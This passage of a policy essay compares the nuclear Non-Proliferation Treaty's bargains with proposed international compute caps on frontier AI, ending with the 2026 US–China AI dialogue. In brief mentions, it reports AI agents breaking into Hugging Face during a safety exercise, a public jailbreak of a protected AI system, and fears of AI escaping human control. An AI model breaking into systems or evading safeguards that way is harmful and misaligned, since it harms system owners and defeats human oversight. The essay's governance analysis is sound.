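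- Non-nuclear states complain about more than warheads. They have cared at least as much about the test ban and about whether talks were taking place.
- Few states have ever sought the bomb, and only fifteen sit on the Security Council at a time, so the outcomes say little about the everyday co-operation for which the argument is strongest.

Kroenig's finding is therefore compatible with the modest effect Knopf expects, but it counts against a strong one. The American arsenal shrank by more than four-fifths, and if other governments had been waiting for such cuts, some change in their behaviour should have been visible.

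Compliance does seem to depend on how others behave, but perhaps more on whether other non-nuclear states keep their promises than on whether the nuclear-weapon states keep theirs. Kaplow (2014) argues that where members rely on reciprocity, an institution's record affects how well they comply later, even if its rules stay the same. He tested this with data on violations of the non-proliferation regime and found strong support. A government that sees others cheat and get away with it learns that its own restraint may go unrewarded. This supports the view that non-nuclear states watch one another, as Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes. It doesn't show that they react the same way when the five nuclear-weapon states fail to negotiate disarmament.

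American officials behaved as if they feared such a reaction. When they could not stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, they asked each government not to test or announce them. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose article the 2017 forum also reviewed, argue that the officials were trying to keep other countries from following. A government that cannot reverse a violation has a reason to keep quiet about it if publicity would encourage others to give up on the rules. Nuti suspects that Washington mainly wanted to avoid quarrels with countries it needed in the Cold War, though it may have had both motives.

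### What dissatisfied governments did

Broken promises do not seem to have caused states to leave the treaty. In more than fifty years, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and it cited American threats and pressure from the IAEA. India's nuclear test in 1974 led officials in several countries to ask whether the treaty was dead, but West Germany and Italy completed their ratification in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

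Few states have left the treaty, but a disillusioned government may still stay because leaving would alarm its neighbours and put its nuclear imports at risk. Dissatisfied states have instead withheld cooperation or built alternatives outside the treaty. Brazil refused the Additional Protocol, citing disarmament, and most of the world's non-nuclear states negotiated the prohibition treaty. Neither response has weakened any state's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but Brazil's refusal has left inspectors with less information than they wanted. That is roughly the size of effect one would expect from Knopf's argument.

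A few scholars go further. Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer argued in *Ditch the NPT* (2021) that non-nuclear states should leave the treaty and rely on the prohibition treaty instead. They think the NPT now mostly protects the privileged position of the five nuclear-weapon states, which have had half a century to act on Article VI. States that switched would still be bound not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they would be leaving in protest and not to build the bomb.

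No government has taken up the proposal, and it has practical problems. Many of the countries whose restraint matters most to their neighbours, such as Japan, Germany, South Korea and Iran, have not joined the prohibition treaty. The departing states would need new inspection agreements, because the old ones would normally lapse. The five nuclear-weapon states would lose some legitimacy, but they would be rid of their most persistent critics at review conferences. A credible threat to leave together might achieve more than leaving, though the history of 1995 suggests that such a threat would be hard to make credible.

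Proposals to leave the treaty for security reasons have come closer to official policy. The American scholars Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that South Korea could lawfully withdraw under Article X because of North Korea's weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might acquire nuclear weapons if the threat grew. That April the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the treaty. Iran's parliament prepared its withdrawal bill in 2025 after Israel began bombing the country.

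Mexico, Austria, Ireland and South Africa have complained longest about disarmament, but none of them has threatened to leave the treaty. The governments that have come closest to leaving were worried about being attacked. In 2023, American reassurance was enough to settle the question in South Korea, even though nobody had offered to disarm.

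## What the treaty's history implies for AI agreements

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the NPT's grand bargain as a model for an international agreement in which most states would accept limits on the most powerful AI systems in return for some of the technology's benefits. States could accept these limits for different reasons, as they did in 1968, so an AI agreement would probably face disputes similar to the treaty's.

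### What states would exchange

Most plans for AI agreements would count computing power, much as nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. Developers train an advanced AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make these chips, so governments could in principle track them.

Three proposals from 2024 applied the treaty's bargain to AI. Cullen O'Keefe named "Chips for Peace" after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from states outside the group. Nicholas Emery-Xu and his co-authors proposed "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits with other states. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick drew on the treaty's peaceful-use clause to propose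 that countries get access to the technology by accepting rules about it.

A more recent proposal would require more of the strongest states. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks such AI is likely to cause human extinction if built with current methods. Their agreement would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than some near-frontier models of 2025 used. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside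 monitored buildings.

| Proposal | Who accepts limits | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members, on their own advanced AI | Shared benefits and access to chips |
| NPT+ | Mainly states without advanced AI | Shared benefits and rules on how others use it |
| Conditional access | States that want the technology | The technology |
| Scher and colleagues | Everyone, including the United States and China | Protection from other countries' AI, and computing power for permitted uses |

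The last proposal differs most from the NPT, because the states with the most advanced AI would give up the most. It also depends least on governments having the same motive. Scher and colleagues want the halt mainly because they fear humans will lose control of AI, but they note that governments worried about war, unemployment or terrorism could support it too. They concede that no government yet has the political will for it and that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead.

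*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and governments don't agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, accepts these differences but argues that nuclear history still offers concepts for analysing rivalry, examples of what fails, and evidence that governments have seriously discussed radical ideas before.

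That is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but a weaker reason to copy it. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

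### Why a limit is harder to loosen than to set

A compute cap limits the computing power that may be used to train an AI system. Article II's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons has no planned end, but most advocates of a cap expect the world to want more powerful AI once it is safe. An agreement that sets a cap therefore needs a relaxation condition, which specifies when the cap will be loosened.

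Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that parties can set a cap on AI without agreeing on why it should be limited, but they must agree on the reasons to decide when to raise the cap. Some may fear AI systems that escape human control, while others may fear engineered pandemics, the loss of nuclear deterrence or mass unemployment. Evidence that one danger has receded is of little use in judging the others.

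The conditions that best track these dangers are also the hardest to check. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is more relevant, but experts disagree about how to measure it. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If passing the first test had been the condition for raising the cap, the parties would have raised it based on a result that didn't hold up.

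A council of experts could make the judgement instead, as scientists do for some environmental agreements. But a government worried about unemployment might reject the verdict of a council worried about rogue AI, and either might be the more cautious. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting the condition's literal terms. Opponents of AI could try to keep the condition from being met, even by causing incidents themselves.

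Existing treaties offer little help with wording the criteria for ending an AI agreement. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that named specific criteria for its own termination. Their exit clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke proposes to postpone the question. The cap would last five years, and during that time a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to these conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke took part of this design from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, under which governments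 promised to study the problem before they accepted binding limits. He puts the limits first because he thinks AI is developing too fast to delay them.

Five years of research and negotiation might bring the parties closer. But postponement worked best in the NPT when the parties already shared an aim, as with the technical details of inspection, which they left to later talks with the IAEA. Finke also ranks accuracy above ease of checking when he weighs possible conditions, because he thinks governments convinced of the danger will care most about getting the answer right. Article VI is a reason to doubt that ranking. "Nuclear disarmament" accurately describes what the non-nuclear states wanted, but the parties have argued about it ever since because nobody can verify "good faith".

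### A hypothetical cap with three reasons behind it

Suppose three states sign an agreement that bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The cautious state wants the cap to stay until researchers can show that stronger AI is safe. The leading state has the best AI and wants to keep rivals and armed groups behind it. The importing state has little AI of its own and signs in return for access to other countries' systems. The agreement provides for a review after five years and obliges the parties to "facilitate" access for peaceful purposes. On the first day all three comply, so their different reasons for signing do not yet matter.

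AI can keep improving under the cap because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that each year they need only a third as much for the same result. After five years, a run at the cap would match one that used 3⁵ = 243 times as much computing power at the start, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. To keep models no stronger than they were in the first year, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Their plan also restricts research on better training methods, partly to slow these gains, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect such research.

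At the five-year review, what each state wants would depend on what had happened in the meantime.

| By the fifth year | Cautious state | Leading state | Importing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that stronger AI is safe | Lower the cap | Keep it | Raise it |
| Researchers agree on a convincing safety method | Raise it | Keep it, since rivals could use the method too | Raise it |
| A country outside the agreement catches up | Keep it, and press the outsider to join | Raise it at once, for itself | Raise it for everyone |

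The cautious, importing and leading states never all want the same thing. The cautious state opposes the importing state until the safety problem is solved, then joins it. The leading state's condition may never be met. Qian, a researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington wanted a bigger lead over China before slowing down. None could clearly say how big, and the implicit answer seemed to be "the larger, the better".

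The nuclear counterpart is the dispute over when the nuclear powers must disarm. On Ford's reading of Article VI, they can always say that the world is not yet safe enough to disarm, and the leading state in AI could make the same argument as long as it had rivals.

The states would also disagree about who had broken the agreement. If a company in the leading state trained three models, each just below the cap, and combined them into a stronger one, the cautious state would call this a breach because the cap was meant to limit capabilities. The leading state would reply that no single training run exceeded the cap. This resembles the dispute over modernising nuclear arsenals, which Article VI does not forbid but which seems to defeat the article's purpose.

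Meanwhile the importing state builds a much larger data centre than its hospitals and universities need. The leading state suspects it of preparing to break the cap, but building the data centre is legal. Iran's enrichment plants caused the same kind of dispute over a government's intentions.

The promise of access would cause a third dispute. After five years the importing state can send questions to models on the leading state's servers, but it has no copy of the models and could be cut off at any time. The leading state says it has facilitated access. The importing state expected its own chips and models, and the cautious state opposes sending either because that would spread the danger. Non-aligned governments and nuclear suppliers have had a similar argument over the phrase "fullest possible exchange" in Article IV. If the leading state then sold its best chips to a friendly country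 outside the agreement, the importing state would have the same complaint as many NPT members in 2008, when suppliers exempted India from their rules.

Finke's procedure would not settle these disagreements, but it would decide who gained from them. Suppose nobody has shown that stronger AI is safe, and the three states cannot agree on conditions. Extending the cap also requires agreement, so the importing state can let it lapse or demand concessions for its consent. If the cap instead stayed in place until everyone agreed to change it, the leading state could block any increase indefinitely. The choice of default when the agreement is drafted therefore decides much of the later bargaining.

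The number of conditions for raising the cap also matters. If the new organisation covered all three dangers on Finke's list, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being controlled within ten years, the chance of controlling all three would be 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the chance of controlling at least one would be 87.5 per cent. A state that wanted to keep the cap would therefore insist on meeting every condition, while a state that wanted to raise it would argue that meeting one was enough. The importing state would probably ask for a fourth condition, on access.

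### The US–China dialogue

A much more modest version of this problem already arose in September 2026, when the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI but could not agree on what to call it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two texts are otherwise close. In both, the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another round in or by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

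President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on his term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference in wording is harmless so far, because a dialogue commits the two governments only to talk. It would matter in an agreement that limited "super intelligence", because Scher and colleagues use the same term for something that does not yet exist.

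The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the governments also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the speech.

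The incident channel could become the first specific duty, if the governments can decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country without authorisation. This example is realistic, since nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents and then agree with the other on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

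On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The promised round of talks had not yet taken place, and it is unclear whether it did before the end of the month.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should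 ensure that AI "remains under human control".

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained what would count as a major operation, or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the campaign. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands. Bessent's version covers far more, but the 2024 agreement was easier to understand because the meaning of "nuclear weapon" is clear.

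Article VI at least gave governments an agreed sentence whose meaning they could dispute. Here one minister has described an understanding that the other side describes differently. The understanding may still be worth having, since the two leaders could build on it, but nobody could show that either had broken it.

The rivalry continues alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent said American AI companies must keep their lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows, partly because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Washington and Moscow could collude to hold other states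 back in the late 1960s, but Washington is now using chips, the most obvious instrument of control, against the partner it would need for a similar arrangement.

### Design choices and their costs

The NPT's history suggests giving the strongest states duties that have deadlines and that other parties can measure. The parties met the 1996 deadline for negotiating a test-ban treaty, but they have never settled whether any state has met the vaguer duty in Article VI. An AI agreement might require the leading states to open every data centre above a stated size to inspectors within 18 months, or to provide a fixed amount of computing time each year to members that lack it.

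Deadlines make failure plain, which is one reason strong states resist them. They do not guarantee results, as the parties found with the fissile-material treaty and the Middle East conference. The superpowers refused obligations with deadlines in 1967, and negotiators who insist on them for the United States and China may end up with no agreement.

A limited term would give weaker states some of the leverage that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, but the agreement might then lapse with no successor, as New START did. Finke warns that AI developers who expected the cap to lapse would prepare for it, perhaps by building up capacity in advance, and that companies would lobby governments as the date drew near. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, allowed any party to end it after a minimum term by giving two years' notice, and Japan did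 so.

Drafters could choose a middle option between a cap that lapses and one that nobody can change. If the parties failed to agree, the cap could rise automatically at a modest rate fixed in advance, such as doubling every year. None of the three states in the example would get all it wanted, so each would have some reason to negotiate. The disadvantage for the cautious state is that the cap would rise even if the danger had grown.

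An agreement can better protect its reviews from a single objector if it separates findings from new duties. The NPT's review conferences put both into one document, so Russia could block all of it in 2022 over a few paragraphs it disliked. The IAEA's board votes on its findings, so Russia and China could not stop it from reporting Iran in September 2026. An AI agreement could let a majority, or a body of inspectors, establish whether a party had exceeded the cap, and require consent only to change the cap.

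The vote on Iran also shows the limits of this arrangement, since Russia and China can still veto any penalty. A majority that finds against the strongest member cannot make it comply. Scher and colleagues start from that fact and would give control of the agreement to an executive council, at first only the United States and China, because it could respond quickly. Either country could block the council, though, and every other member would be in the position that non-nuclear states disliked in 1968. Finke suggests a compromise in which a chosen group of parties could approve the next phase, but this leaves the awkward question of who belongs to the group.

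An AI agreement that inspected every party would avoid one of the NPT's oldest grievances, the unequal duty to accept inspectors. There is also a practical reason to inspect the strongest states, which have the most advanced AI systems. Scher and colleagues propose placing inspectors where the chips are and letting the United States and China each check the other independently.

Governments and companies would have to expose valuable secrets to do this. Jeffrey Ding, whose research Hatz describes, studied American help to other countries with nuclear safety and found that more complex technology took more trust to share, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Governments would also want to exempt military computing, as the NPT's safeguards exempt naval reactors. Such an exemption would be much harder to police for a data centre that serves both an army and a research laboratory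 than for a submarine.

The details of any counting rule also matter. If an advanced chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored buildings could reach their monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week, and the forbidden 10²⁴ in about two years. Ten such groups could reach the forbidden total in about ten weeks if their owner could link them without losing efficiency. Each group could look innocent on its own, as could each small theft from a large reprocessing plant.

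A state that leaves an agreement should not be able to keep what it built or received as a member, the way North Korea kept its plutonium plants. An AI agreement could require a departing state to return chips or stop using them. Finke mentions a stronger idea, in which members jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding theirs. That would make cheating much harder, but it would also let one member shut down another's hospitals or banks in an unrelated dispute. Iran's experience with Eurodif, the enrichment company that never delivered Iran's uranium, suggests that governments would distrust such dependence.

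The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which gives other governments time to respond. Finke's four months are meant instead to let members leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider starts to catch up. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. A notice period that short protects the leading state but gives the others little warning. He would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

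### Where the comparison fails

The NPT binds governments, which controlled most of the dangerous nuclear activity in 1968, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. A government that signed a cap on AI would need domestic laws to enforce it, and Triolo makes the same point even about an incident channel. This is a difference of degree, since private firms also sold reactors and West German industry lobbied over the treaty's inspection article. But no reactor company had a product that its own government was racing to adopt while negotiating limits on it.

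AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The NPT is reviewed every five years, more than eight times as long, so under a similar schedule the lagging country could in principle catch up well before a review. Many of the models a cap was written for would be obsolete before its first review. More frequent reviews would help, although each one would give the parties another chance to fall out over their reasons for the agreement.

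Unlike nuclear material, AI models can be copied. Inspectors detect a theft of plutonium because the plant then has less of it. Stealing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A company can also publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controlling chips, accept that nuclear history offers no parallel to this, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Limits on training would still slow the creation of new models but could do little about the spread of existing ones.

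The largest difference is that AI's peaceful uses may be harder to separate from its dangerous ones. Suppliers can provide a country with reactors, fuel and cancer treatment while withholding enrichment and reprocessing. With AI, the model that helps a biologist design a medicine may also help someone design a weapon. Access through monitored servers is the closest equivalent to supplying fuel without an enrichment plant, because the owner can refuse dangerous requests and keep the weights. But the customer then depends on the supplier's goodwill, and Iran gave that kind of dependence as its reason for enriching uranium itself.

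A government that fears losing control of AI sees danger in building the most advanced systems, whoever builds them. The NPT made the world safer each time another state renounced the bomb, even while the superpowers kept theirs. An AI agreement with the same structure would restrain the countries least likely to build the dangerous systems and leave the most likely ones free. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will obtain AI might reasonably accept that, but the cautious state in the example could not. Proposals modelled closely on the NPT therefore address the leading state's reason for a cap much better than the cautious state's.

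### The case for open wording

A defender of the NPT's drafters can argue, with good evidence, that the treaty could not have been concluded if its duties had been precise. The superpowers would not accept specific disarmament measures, and they settled the question of American bombs in Europe through deliberate ambiguity. If the non-nuclear states had insisted on more than a vague promise on disarmament, they would probably have got neither disarmament nor a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons.

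The same argument applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. Governments agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about nuclear war. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Requiring every government to endorse one theory of the risk would exclude most of them, and Scher and colleagues are right that a state need not fear misalignment to support a halt. A loose first agreement can also lead to a stricter one. Governments first promised little more than research on the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol.

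Open wording has served the NPT best where the parties had no further decision to make. Article II requires the same restraint of non-nuclear states every year, so it has never mattered that some accept it out of fear of a neighbour and others in hope of disarmament. A compute cap is different because its parties must keep deciding whether to change it, and their reasons for accepting it will determine what they decide. The agreement can safely leave open their ultimate aims and the name of the technology, but it needs to specify what happens if they still disagree on the review date.

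Agreeing on that in advance may be just as hard, since each state can work out which default would favour it. But governments find it easier to accept a procedure when they don't yet know who will gain from it. The NPT's negotiators managed this once, in Article X, which set out how the parties would later decide on the treaty's extension. That procedure produced a binding decision in 1995, although many of the parties disliked the result.
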